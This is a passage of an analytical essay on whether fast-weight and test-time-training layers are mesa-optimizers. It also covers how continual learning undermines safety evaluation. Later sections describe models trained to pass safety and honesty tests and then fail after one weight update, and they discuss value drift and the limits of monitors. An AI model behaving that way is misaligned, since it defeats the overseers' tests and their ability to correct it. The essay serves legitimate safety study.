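| Gradient ascent | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

The severe failure with ascent doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, because the slow weights could not adapt to the change. A network may be able to work with either sign, but its slow weights have to be adapted to the sign its inner loop uses.

These models depend heavily on their updates, since perplexity more than quadruples without them. They depend much less on the explicit correction, whose removal raises perplexity by about 3%. The test used a single novel, which may have been in the training data, and it didn't measure whether the models can replace an outdated fact. Because of the normalization, the rest of the gradient still depends on what the memory returns, so some correction may survive.

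The form of the inner objective still matters, because training can adapt to some objectives better than to others. Tang and colleagues found squared error and the dot product equally good, but absolute error and root-mean-square error were not competitive.

A layer's update can thus be a true gradient step, and the network can fail without that update, even though the network can work without the objective decreasing. For LaCT and ViTTT, knowing the inner objective lets us work out how the fast weights change, but not what the network uses them for.

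## Whether these layers count as mesa-optimizers

A mesa-optimizer, in the 2019 definition, is a trained network that runs its own optimization, which arose in training because it helped with the task. Networks with fast weights or a built-in energy function also run optimizations, but they differ in what they adjust, what they adjust it toward and how close they get. Two research groups have already classified many of these designs, though they did so to find better ones.

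### Two classifications and a disagreement

Wang and colleagues describe a layer by three design choices: how much weight each key-value pair gets, what class of functions the memory belongs to, and which algorithm fits the function to the pairs. A forget gate, for example, gives older pairs less weight.

Miras, the framework of Behrouz and colleagues, describes a model by four choices: the memory's architecture, its inner objective (which they call "attentional bias"), a retention gate that controls forgetting, and the learning algorithm. Almost all the earlier models they classified this way use squared error or the dot product as the objective, and most take plain gradient steps. They then built models that fill some of the gaps. One of these, Yaad, uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a single odd token can't move the memory very far.

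The two frameworks give linear attention different objectives. In Miras, it takes a gradient step on the dot product at each token. Wang and colleagues derive it as one gradient step, of size 1 from an empty memory, on half the total squared error over all pairs. Both give W = (2.2, 1.6) in the two-key example, where the step lowers the squared-error objective from 2.5 to 0.9. If a text instead consists of the first pair repeated three times, the memory returns 3 instead of 1, and the squared-error objective rises from 1.5 to 6, while the dot-product objective falls as always. So an update rule doesn't determine which objective a layer has, and under the squared-error description, linear attention sometimes makes its objective worse.

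At the other extreme is the Mesa layer, whose name alludes to mesa-optimization. In von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, the layer minimizes the squared error over all pairs so far, plus a penalty on large weights. (It can also give older pairs less weight.) The solution has a formula:

y = G (H + Λ)⁻¹ q, where G = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ and H = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ

G is the memory that linear attention would build, H measures how the keys overlap, and Λ sets the penalty. In the two-key example, G is (2.2, 1.6), and with a negligible penalty, multiplying it by the inverse of H gives (1, 1.75), the memory that returns both values exactly. In models with up to a billion weights, MesaNet had lower perplexity than DeltaNet, Mamba2 and an ordinary transformer built on the same base, though the transformer was better at recalling details from the text.

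### The cases side by side

| Design | What it varies | Inner objective | Who fixes its form | Who fixes its content | How close it gets to the optimum | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | A matrix | Minus the dot product of value and output | Later readers | Training, through keys and values | There is no optimum | Until the text ends |
| Delta layers | A matrix | Squared error on the current pair | Designers | Training, through keys and values | One step, which can be exact for that pair | Until later writes or forgetting remove it |
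| Mesa layer | A matrix, never written out | Squared error on all pairs, plus a penalty | Designers | Training, through keys and values | The optimum, within a tolerance | One token, then solved again |
| TTT-Linear, TTT-MLP, Titans | The weights of a small model | Squared error on the current pairs | Designers | Training, through keys and values | One step per token | Until the text ends |
| Hope | Several small networks | Squared error against self-made targets | Designers | Training, then the text | One step toward a moving target | Until the text ends, in the nested version |
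| TTT-E2E | Feed-forward weights | Next-token loss | Designers | The text | One step per chunk | Until the text ends |
| Softmax attention as a Hopfield step | A query | Hopfield energy | Later readers | Training, through keys and queries | One step, close if patterns are well separated | One layer |
| Energy Transformer | The representations of all patches | A written energy formula | Designers | Training, through stored patterns and projections | About 12 small steps | One input |
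| Energy-Based Transformer | A predicted distribution | A learned energy | Mostly training | Training | A few steps, with no guarantee of descent | One prediction |

The argument for calling such networks mesa-optimizers is that they optimize an explicit objective, and that training, rather than the programmer, determines what this objective rewards. The inner objective can therefore diverge from the base objective, as "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) warned.

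### Is there an explicit objective?

Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, so a layer that trains a small model seems to qualify easily, though much depends on how strictly we read their definition, which requires "search" and an objective "explicitly represented" in the system.

One gradient step may seem too little to count as optimization, and an exact solution may seem more than enough, but the same arithmetic can be both. A layer called Longhorn chooses the new memory that minimizes

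½‖W − Wₜ₋₁‖² + (δ/2)‖vₜ − W kₜ‖²

The first term of Longhorn's objective keeps the memory close to its old value, and the second fits the new key-value pair. Wang and colleagues show that the exact solution is a delta-rule update with step size δ/(1 + δ‖k‖²). With δ = 1 and a key of length 1, the step size is ½. This update solves Longhorn's problem exactly but goes only halfway toward fitting the current pair, so we can't tell whether a layer optimizes by counting its steps.

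Von Oswald and colleagues compute the Mesa layer's output with the conjugate gradient method, which improves a candidate answer step by step until the remaining error is small enough. This is a search over adjusted queries, and the layer never writes out the best matrix. A program could instead invert H + Λ directly and get the same output without trying any candidates. If a search has to compare candidates, only the conjugate gradient version is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues could accept this, because their definition concerns internal structure. But two layers with identical outputs pose the same risks, so the distinction can't matter much for safety here.

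A looser reading counts far too many systems as optimizers. Wang and colleagues show that softmax attention exactly solves a regression problem, because a weighted average of the values is the point with the smallest weighted squared distance to them. Every average has this property, so the looser reading would also include a spreadsheet that averages exam marks, which nobody would call an optimizer in a sense that matters for safety.

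*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, an earlier paper whose first author is also von Oswald, used "mesa-optimizers" for trained transformers that learn models by gradient descent as they process their input. In the forum discussion *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, davidad took this as "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another commenter, nostalgebraist, called the label "vacuous", arguing that a program with one fixed update can't switch to a different objective, and that if we don't require that ability, we can describe any program as optimizing something. The blog post *Gradient descent in activation space* adds that in the paper's cleanest case, one gradient step for a linear model is also just one matrix multiplication.

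The forum post accepts that an optimizer should be a search process that can be pointed at different targets, but raises the question of how much of a network can change before it becomes a new network rather than the old one with a new target. For the built-in layers, the answer depends on what we mean by a target. A delta layer given the value 5 instead of 2 will fit 5 with the same code, but it needs a new update rule to minimize a loss other than squared error. An Energy-Based Transformer is more flexible because its descent procedure minimizes whatever energy the network computes.

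Being able to change the target isn't enough either, because linear attention also stores whatever value it receives. A more useful test is whether the layer reaches its target from different starting points. With a key of length 1 and a full step, a delta layer returns the target value of 2 for k₂ after the write, regardless of what its memory held before, while linear attention returns 2 plus whatever it already returned for k₂. By this test, delta layers and the Mesa layer have a real claim to be optimizers, and linear attention doesn't.

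Some layers compare alternatives. *Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives each layer several linear memories. For each entry of the value, the layer measures every memory's prediction error and gives more of the update to memories with smaller errors. If two equally favored memories have errors of 0 and 2, their shares are about 88% and 12%. This is close to selection by score in the ordinary sense, but the layer selects among memories and uses the score only to decide where to store new information.

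Most of these layers don't compute the value of their objective. A delta layer calculates the error and multiplies it by the key, but never squares the error to get the loss. The Energy-Based Transformer best fits the phrase "explicitly represented", since its network outputs the energy and the descent procedure differentiates it.

### Does training choose the objective?

Programmers don't directly specify a mesa-objective. Most of the built-in layers meet this condition only partly, because designers choose the form of the inner objective and leave its content to training.

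Whether training shapes a layer's targets depends on the design. NVIDIA sorts test-time training into methods that bind keys to values, like the layers of Sun and colleagues, and methods that use the network's final task loss, like the model of Tandon and colleagues. Training shapes the targets in the first group but not in the second, where the target is the next token. In Hope, the text also shapes the targets.

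The Energy-Based Transformer again comes closest to being a mesa-optimizer, because training determines which predictions get a low energy. The energy also ranks possible outputs, as a mesa-objective does. A key-value layer's objective ranks possible memories instead, and the network produces its output only after further processing.

The term "mesa-optimizer" also applies to a network as a whole. In Kimi K3, thousands of small memories each take gradient steps on their own errors, but these errors don't add up to an objective that the whole network minimizes. TTT-E2E and the Energy-Based Transformer each have a single inner objective for the network's predictions, though in TTT-E2E the designers chose that objective.

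### Can it diverge from the base objective?

In the 2019 paper, the base objective and the mesa-objective both score a network's behavior, so their scores can match or differ. In these layers, the inner objective of key-value binding scores the memory matrix, while next-token loss scores predictions. This difference is present from the start and is harmless if the rest of the network uses the memory well. Networks trained with a reversed inner objective predicted about as well as the originals, so in those designs we can't infer the network's behavior from its inner objective.

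The comparison is more direct when both objectives score predictions. Researchers have seen the two objectives diverge, for instance when a TTT-E2E model learned from its own output or when an Energy-Based Transformer trained with a fixed step size took extra steps.

These failures don't look much like the paper's agent that seeks red objects instead of doors. That agent still moves skillfully through a new maze, so an observer could work out what it is seeking, whereas the failing language models became repetitive or less accurate. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *behavioral objective* for the goal one would infer from a system's behavior using a perfect method. Even a bottle cap has one, though it may be as trivial as "behave like a bottle cap". They expect a mesa-optimizer to have a more meaningful one, because it systematically selects outputs that serve its objective. Nobody could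 infer from the text Kimi K3 writes an objective made up of thousands of squared errors between internal vectors.

### Optimizers by design

The 2019 paper discusses two systems with built-in optimization and distinguishes them from optimizers that arise through training. TreeQN, by Farquhar and colleagues, is a game-playing agent that estimates the value of an action by searching a tree of possible futures. It represents the states in that tree as learned vectors, not game images. Hubinger and colleagues call it "an optimizer by design" and add that training might produce a similar algorithm in a network without one built in.

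Universal Planning Networks, by Srinivas and colleagues, are even closer to test-time training layers. The network starts with a tentative list of actions, predicts the state they would lead to, and then changes the actions by gradient descent to bring that state closer to a goal. As in Sun and colleagues' layers, people wrote the gradient descent and the form of the objective, while training supplied the objective's content, which here is the internal representation the network uses to measure distance from the goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a learned system that performs optimization, but note that the optimization is "built-in". They also cite research showing that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms, so in principle training could find the whole planner.

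If a planner that adjusts actions toward a goal doesn't count as learned optimization, a memory that adjusts a matrix toward some values shouldn't either. So, strictly speaking, containing these layers isn't enough to make a network a mesa-optimizer.

Training arguably still affects whether the network uses the optimizer. The trained TTT-Linear models in Hu's test, for example, depended heavily on their updates. This fits the part of the 2019 definition that says a mesa-optimizer performs optimization because it is useful for the task. But the definition also requires training to find the optimization algorithm, and here training only kept one that was already there.

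The strict answer leaves part of the safety question open, because the paper raises two separate problems, unintended optimization and inner alignment. Unintended optimization isn't a problem in a layer whose designers deliberately built in the optimizer. Inner alignment still can be, since a hand-written algorithm can pursue a badly learned objective just as well as a learned algorithm can. An agent that used built-in gradient descent to plan toward a learned goal would deserve as much scrutiny as one whose planner was itself learned.

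### Learning is not the same as choosing

Another objection is that these layers learn but don't choose actions by their consequences. Alignment researchers had a similar dispute in 2020 about experiments by Matt Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind. Botvinick's team had used reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, to train a recurrent network on a series of related tasks. In some tasks, the network had to learn which of several options gave the most reward. It kept improving within a task even when its weights were frozen. The forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* presented this as one learning algorithm giving rise to another, and some readers took the result as evidence that mesa-optimization was likely.

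Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that the result followed from basic theory. If a network doesn't know which option gives the best reward, a good strategy has to depend on the rewards so far. Good performance therefore doesn't show that the network contains a search. Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, suggested that the network might perform well by picking the image with the best rewards over the last ten steps nine times out of ten, and a random image otherwise. Following this rule doesn't involve considering possible actions and scoring their outcomes.

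A third commenter answered that researchers in this area believe their networks do something more sophisticated. They think the network tracks the statistics an ideal reasoner would need, such as how often each option has produced a reward, and applies a simple decision rule to them. That would be real inference, but it needn't involve a search over plans. Hubinger agreed that the experiments weren't evidence about internal structure, although the 2019 paper had called this line of work the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers.

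We can read a delta layer's algorithm, so we can see where the learning ends and the choosing would begin. Suppose a network has to choose between two slot machines. One of its memories uses the key (1, 0) for machine A, the key (0, 1) for machine B, and the payout as the value. With a step size of ½, each play moves the estimate for that machine halfway to the latest payout. If A pays 1 twice and B pays 0, the memory returns 0.75 for A and 0 for B. This is a standard rule for learning the value of actions, and the network could use it with all its slow weights frozen.

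The built-in layer's memory supplies an estimate for each machine, but some other part of the network has to look up both estimates and pick the larger one. Training would have to supply that comparison. Together, the memory and the comparison would select an action by its expected result, in a very small way.

### Objectives about vectors

The slot-machine memory's inner objective is to record payouts accurately, not to obtain high ones. The layer reduces squared error, so it stores a payout of 0 as accurately as a payout of 1. Its values may represent events in the world, but its objective measures only the distance between two vectors.

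Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures extend to the real world. But a delta layer has no way to rank one future text above another, because its step uses only the current key-value pair and the outer loop doesn't reward it for making later pairs easier to store.

A model that trains on its own output is a partial exception, because its updates affect the text it learns from next. The repetitive text in Luo and colleagues' experiments was presumably easy to predict, so the model could reach a low inner loss by changing its input. But no step compared possible future texts or selected the repetitive one.

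In the discussion of von Oswald's earlier paper, one participant argued that most of the concern about optimizers doesn't apply to a system that never works out the real-world consequences of its outputs. Another objected that if only systems that work out those consequences count as optimizers, then ordinary gradient descent isn't one. Both points seem right. Gradient descent is an optimizer, but using it to fit a line to data raises no worry about power-seeking. In a footnote to the 2019 paper, its authors say their ultimate concern is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to expect coherent objectives, but they don't know whether it is necessary or sufficient.

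### A search across many layers

A network could still carry out a search by using many layers together. Suppose that, in a text, the left door leads to the library, the right door leads to the cellar, and there is a prize in the library. One memory could store where each door leads, and a memory in a later layer could store what each room contains. The network could look up "left door", get "library", then look that up and get "prize", while other heads did the same for the right door. A still later layer could compare the results. The network would then be choosing a door by its predicted outcome, even though each memory only returned values for keys.

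The number of layers would limit how many steps ahead the network could look for each token, unless it wrote intermediate results into its output and continued from them. The search wouldn't depend on gradient descent, since softmax attention can do the same lookups. If training produced such a search, the network would be a mesa-optimizer even on the strict definition, and the built-in optimizers would serve only as its memory.

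Behavior can give the first hint of such a search. Suppose the network has learned to take the left door, and the text then says that the prize has moved to the cellar. A network that works out where the doors lead should switch to the right door at once, without having tried it. One that has only stored that the left door led to the prize should keep going left until it fails to find the prize there. An immediate switch isn't conclusive evidence of search, because training on enough similar stories could produce a shortcut for this case. Researchers would need to test the network on new combinations of doors, rooms and goals, preferably with longer chains than in training.

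Better evidence would come from inside the network. Researchers could check whether the network, before settling on an answer, represents options it ends up rejecting, with a score for each. They could then change one score and see whether the choice changes as predicted. Fast weights make part of this easier, because software can already save and restore them. A researcher could edit a saved memory to record that the left door leads to the cellar, change nothing else, and see whether the network now takes the right-hand door. If the same circuit also found a key or an exit when the text made that the goal, it would meet nostalgebraist's demand for a process with a changeable target.

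Researchers have studied a related question, whether a language model's layers successively improve one prediction. They train a simple decoder for each layer to predict the next token from that layer's activations, and accuracy rises from layer to layer. A commenter on *Gradient descent in activation space* points out that this proves little, because later layers of any network should contain more useful features. An image classifier that first finds lines, then eyes and then faces would give the same result. A better test is whether one decoder works on every layer, which would mean that the layers share a single representation and keep revising it. A decoder trained on one layer loses a little accuracy when applied to another, and loses more the farther apart the layers are. The commenter found this suggestive but not convincing. Even a clear result would show only that the network refines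 a guess, whereas a search must also score and reject alternatives.

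## Whether a built-in optimizer makes a learned one less likely

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues tentatively suggested that a network with a built-in optimizer should have less need to learn one of its own, and that its designers may be able to specify or directly train that optimizer's objective. Their main example of a built-in optimizer was tree search, which does a very different job from a memory that fits keys to values.

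### What tree search takes over

Hubinger and colleagues reasoned that the more optimization the programmers' code does, the less the trained part has to do. The best chess, Go and shogi programs of the time, for example, combined a hand-written tree search that looked ahead through possible moves with a trained network that estimated how promising each position was. The researchers thought that a network without this search would plausibly have to learn something like it to play well.

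Their paper also contains a simple model of when training favors a learned optimizer, which helps to show what this argument depends on. Suppose a task has N kinds of situation that each need a different policy, and training has P units of optimization to spend. Training can spend them on tuning the network's responses, but then each situation gets only 1/N of the effort. It can also spend f(x) units on finding a network that does x units of optimization itself, in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then gets

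(P − f(x))/N + x

If f(x) is x², for example, this total is highest at x = N/2, so the best network does 5 units of its own optimization when there are 10 kinds of situation and 10 units when there are 20. Varied tasks therefore favor learned optimizers.

In this model, a built-in optimizer doesn't change the best x, because it adds the same h units whatever x is. It reduces the need for learned optimization only if it does the same work, leaving little for learned search to add. Tree search in chess meets this condition because it already chooses the move. Built-in layers could also raise the best x by supplying parts that a learned optimizer needs, such as a good working memory. If that lowered f(x) to x²/2, the best x would double.

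A delta layer fits a function to key-value pairs, so it can most directly replace a learned version of the same fit. Researchers proposed the Mesa layer, for example, because trained transformers seemed to approximate a least-squares fit over several layers. But building in this kind of optimizer doesn't necessarily remove the danger of another one forming by itself, because a memory that fits vectors doesn't choose between actions. A network that has to choose would still need to learn how to compare its options.

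### What training builds around the layers

If built-in optimizers removed the need for learned algorithms, networks that contain them should learn fewer algorithms. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, but some experiments are relevant.

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether MesaNet could infer the grammar of an artificial language from examples in its context. The languages came from randomly generated rules that did not appear in training. MesaNet did better than other recurrent designs and matched a transformer. The built-in regression may account for much of this performance by itself. If every recent pattern of symbols has its own key, at right angles to the others, the least-squares answer for a key is the average of the values that followed it. That average gives the frequency of each next symbol. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether training added another algorithm.

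Better evidence comes from a released model, Qwen3.5-9B, in which three Gated DeltaNet layers precede each layer of softmax attention. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave it a list of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", and asked for the value of one word. An attention layer looks up the answer, and the block of three delta layers just before it works out which entry to look for. The delta layers do not store the pairs and return the answer themselves, as one might expect.

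The researchers established this by copying the block's fast weights between two runs that had the same list but different questions. For example, when they copied them from a run that asked about "banana" into one that asked about "ginger", the model gave the value for "banana". The answer switched in this way in 99% of cases. Copying the fast weights of two earlier blocks had no effect.

Training evidently produced this circuit, since nobody designed the layers to divide the work this way. The circuit doesn't depend on the delta rule. Zeng and colleagues found the same division of labor in IBM's Granite 4.0 models, whose recurrent layers use Mamba-2 and don't correct errors. When they removed the relevant blocks from a Granite model with 7 billion weights, its accuracy fell to zero. They then inserted the block from Qwen, with linear maps to translate between the two models' representations,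 and accuracy rose to 94%. Any recurrent state that can carry the question forward seems to be enough.

The circuit retrieves an item but doesn't plan, and the experiments used one artificial task. Still, the experiments show that training can build an algorithm that spans several layers and uses the built-in memories as parts. We could not have predicted from the name "key-value memory" what those parts do.

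For planning, the closest evidence comes from agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level impossible. These agents have recurrent layers but no built-in planner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues found that the agents form internal plans, which develop over successive recurrent steps and causally affect their actions. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that recurrence reduces the depth such agents need. When computation per step was tightly limited, the best recurrent agent had four layers and achieved a higher return than the best non-recurrent agent, which had eight.

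So agents can learn to plan when they have a recurrent state and a task that rewards looking ahead. The Sokoban agents use a variant of the LSTM, however, and no published study appears to have looked for plans in networks with delta or test-time training layers. A direct test would be to train agents that differ only in their recurrent layer, then look for plans in each. Adding an agent with a built-in tree search would show whether that kind of optimizer displaces a learned one.

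### What a delta layer can compute

Hubinger and colleagues also listed features that should make learned optimization more likely. One is greater model capacity, meaning that the network can represent a wider range of algorithms, and they give recurrent networks as an example. Another is the ability to save and recall intermediate results, which gives the network more time to complete a long computation. Fast-weight layers are recurrent and save results, and correcting errors also lets them compute things that linear attention can't.

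Irie and Gershman explain the difference using the transition matrix, by which a layer multiplies its old state before it adds new content. For linear attention this is the identity matrix, so the old content stays as it was. For a delta layer with a key of length 1, it is

I − β k kᵀ

A simple test is parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. A linear-attention layer can count the ones, but the network must then determine whether the count is odd, and limited numerical precision makes this impossible once the count is large enough. A delta layer can instead keep a single number that starts at 1. If the target value is zero, each update multiplies that number by 1 − β. With β = 2 at every one and β = 0 at every zero, the number changes sign only at the ones, so its final sign gives the parity.

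The original DeltaNet can't do this because it keeps β between 0 and 1, so a higher old answer can never produce a lower new one. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) summarizes more general proofs by Grazzi and colleagues. A finite-precision linear recurrent network can't solve parity if all the eigenvalues of its transition matrices (the factors by which a matrix stretches or flips particular directions) are positive. But a network whose transition matrices are products of delta-type matrices can recognize any regular language, meaning any set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognize.

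With β = 2, the error on the current pair changes sign but keeps its size, so the squared error stays the same. The layer solves parity with a step that makes no progress on its inner objective, which is odd for a layer viewed as an optimizer. Training would have produced a layer that uses the delta rule as a switch rather than for learning.

*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi et al., 2026) extended this to Kimi Delta Attention by also letting the forget gates become negative. A gate of −1 reflects one coordinate, a delta update with β = 2 reflects the state again, and two reflections make a rotation. With gates (−1, 1) and key (1, 1)/√2, repeated updates take a memory of (1, 0) to (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0), so the layer can count in cycles of four. One such layer can track any reshuffling of four objects, while the known construction with Gated DeltaNet uses four layers. The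 change reduces speed by only 3% to 4%.

These results make learned optimization somewhat more plausible in delta layers than in linear attention, because a planner has to track how hypothetical moves would change a position. But the gains require wider parameter ranges than the standard versions use. Siems and colleagues also found that in models with 1.3 billion weights, the extended layer predicted text about as well as ordinary Kimi Delta Attention, so the extra power was apparently of little use for language modeling at that scale. An LSTM can solve parity too, so replacing an ordinary recurrent network with delta layers may even reduce what the network can compute.

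### Specifying the objective

The second claim concerns pseudo-alignment, where a system performs well in training but pursues the wrong objective. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and an agent is rewarded when the lamp is on. An agent that seeks button presses and one that seeks lamplight would both press the button as often as they can, so their behavior in training doesn't reveal which objective they have.

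Hard-coded optimization can avoid this problem. Designers could train a model to predict the reward and have a hand-written planner choose actions for which the model predicts a high reward. The model is then trained on the accuracy of its predictions, even where a wrong prediction would have led to the right action. In the example, a model that predicts the reward will arrive when the button is pressed would be wrong for ten seconds each time, and training would correct it.

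However, different learned objectives can fit the same training data and still differ outside it. A predictor could learn that the reward comes ten seconds after a button press, which is always true in training. If the bulb burns out, the planner will keep pressing the button even though the light no longer comes on.

Key-value layers mostly lack even this partial advantage. Training shapes their targets only through the whole network's predictions, as it would shape a mesa-objective, and nothing checks the targets directly. TTT-E2E comes closer to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, because its targets come from the text itself.

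Even a fully specified inner objective covers only what the memory learns. If a network's other layers contained a learned planner, that planner could use the memories to pursue some other goal even while they minimized their specified loss perfectly.

### Reading the fast weights

A built-in optimizer might still help with safety by making a network easier to inspect. In a delta layer, software can record the step size, the error and the whole memory matrix at any point in a text. Researchers know exactly what each number does in the update, which isn't true of most activations in a neural network.

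Engineers already use some of these numbers. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) describes a layer that multiplies the step size by the length of the error vector to find the tokens that change the memory most. The layer then keeps exact copies of their keys and values, because later writes may damage what the matrix stored about them. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the step sizes to trace influence in DeltaNet models that learn from tables of data. For an item written at position s, the smallest share that can remain at the end is

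βₛ × (1 − βₛ₊₁) × (1 − βₛ₊₂) × …

If every step size is 0.1, this minimum falls from 0.1 for the latest item to about 0.035 for one written ten steps earlier.

Hu recorded the steps inside trained TTT-Linear models and found them very small. Under a plain delta rule, the median step in each layer would correct between 0.1% and 4% of the error. These figures are only a rough guide because the layers normalize their outputs, but they suggest that the memories accumulate many small changes and rarely store a fact in a single write.

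The content of the memory is harder to read. In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Larson (2026) trained a small DeltaNet variant with two memories to remember 32 new pairs per text, and it reached 99.95% accuracy. Erasing the first memory before the question reduced accuracy to 3.4% or less, while erasing the second made almost no difference, which shows that the model keeps the pairs in the first. Larson then trained linear decoders to recover the stored values from what the memories return, but they failed. A decoder did much better on the network's final activations, after the later layers had processed the result. Larson points out that other decoders might succeed, but a simple matrix with a known update rule was evidently not easy to interpret.

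Designers can build a network so that its stored content is easier to read. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) stores information in separate slots, and the researchers logged which tokens each slot had last stored. In one test, the model had to find a six-digit number in a text of about 4,000 tokens. As it wrote each digit, the researchers could see which slots it read and where in the text their content came from. Some slots returned the wrong digit, but the model combined 16 slots and gave the right number. This method helps trace a fact to its source, but it wouldn't show what the network uses the fact for.

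The inner loss seems to be a poor indicator of dangerous behavior. In the LaCT and ViTTT experiments, lowering it with extra steps made the models perform worse, and in the parity example it stays unchanged while the layer does useful work. A high loss mainly means that the memory didn't hold the right value, so a monitor based on it would react to unfamiliar names and telephone numbers. No published work seems to use inner losses to detect misaligned goals. The experiment on Qwen3.5 is more promising, because Zeng and colleagues edited the fast weights and predicted how the answer would change. A similar edit could test whether a network's choice depends on a particular stored belief.

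### Memory that outlasts a session

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues mentioned a more extreme design, which they called "completely hypothetical", where a network keeps its state from one episode to the next and so could learn over the long term. Such a design is now easy to build. The online version of test-time training from 2020 kept its changes from one image to the next, and serving software can already save a language model's fast weights. However, the layers in released models still start each unrelated text from the same fixed values.

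If the slow weights are fixed and the fast weights reset to the same values before each session, the whole model is still a fixed function of its input text, apart from any randomness in choosing words. The inner loop runs during safety tests just as it does in use, and developers can reproduce a failure by supplying the same text. A bad update disappears when the session ends, and one user's session can't change another's.

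Even with the reset, testers need long texts, including texts written by the model itself. A million tokens can move the fast weights far from where a brief test question leaves them. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, models that learned from their own output deteriorated within a single stream of 128,000 tokens.

Resetting fast weights also stops only one kind of lasting memory. An assistant that saves notes and rereads them later can carry information between sessions while all its weights stay fixed. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd counts any learning that persists beyond a session as memory. He expects systems with such memory to accumulate new beliefs and behaviors, which may change how well aligned they are in practice. Saved fast weights would have the same effect as notes, but would be harder for people to inspect unless interpretability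 improves.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers usually train a model, test it and then release it with its weights fixed. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, illustrates how continual learning would upset this order with an imaginary coding assistant. If the assistant keeps learning from its users, the version they use after a few months is no longer the one that passed the tests. Stephanie Chan's 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, makes the same point about alignment methods, many of which assume a single static model. In slides from February 2026, Chan writes that with dynamic models, much of evaluation and alignment "goes out the window".

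*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) supports a version of this worry by proving that no test of a model's answers, however many questions it includes, can guarantee good behavior after even one update. This is because different weights can produce the same answers but respond differently to training.

For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights gives the same answers whether the weights are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). Suppose we train each version for one gradient step on a harmless example, where the input is 1 and the correct output is 1.1, using half the squared error and a step size of 0.1. The first model's output rises from 1 to about 1.02, while the second's jumps to about 2.00, far past the target. Bakman and colleagues prove that in a network with enough weights, someone could arrange for such a jump to produce any chosen forbidden answer.

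Researchers have also built language models that behave well until their weights are updated. The training method rewards good answers from the current weights and bad answers after one gradient step on unrelated, harmless data. The models passed tests of safety, honesty and the removal of private information, then failed them after a single update. The researchers trained the models to fail, so the results don't show how often this would happen by accident. But the outer loop in test-time training also selects weights for how they perform after an update. Developers could in principle use the same method to train for good behavior after updates.

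Lasting updates could also change a model's goals more gradually. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this might happen. Developers could lose control over how the model generalizes from new experience, an agent could reflect on its objectives and revise them, or goals could spread between copies of a model through shared memory or online learning. Safety training is currently among the last changes a model undergoes before release, an advantage that continual learning would remove.

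One response is to test the model repeatedly. In an interview with Behrouz, the podcast host Nathan Labenz objected that nobody could rerun a full set of evaluations after every update. Smaller checks might still catch a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) first compares two samples of answers from the same model to measure how much apparent change is noise. It then fine-tunes models on medical advice, varying the share that is subtly harmful, to test whether the method can detect a known amount of drift. A single overall score would have missed the change, because only some of the measured traits shifted.

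Developers could also save a tested version and return to it if a check fails, or reject updates that make behavior worse. Luo and colleagues did something similar by rejecting updates that made predictions worse. In a later summary, Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the behavior after updates. Built-in layers have some advantage because their update rule is short and known in advance, and most of the network never changes. A small change can still matter, as when copied fast weights made Qwen3.5 answer a different question.

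In that interview, Behrouz called continual learning both an opportunity and a huge threat. A model could learn what a particular person values and serve that person better, but its own values could also drift. Behrouz admitted to having no concrete solution to this drift, but suggested two partial defenses. A model could check new information before moving it into slower, more lasting layers, and the learned step size could filter out surprising but irrelevant input. Titans already has the second defense, though Behrouz doesn't expect it to withstand a determined attack. Because training sets the step sizes to improve prediction, the filter learns to reject input that makes text harder to predict. It would let through a harmful instruction that helps the model predict what comes next.
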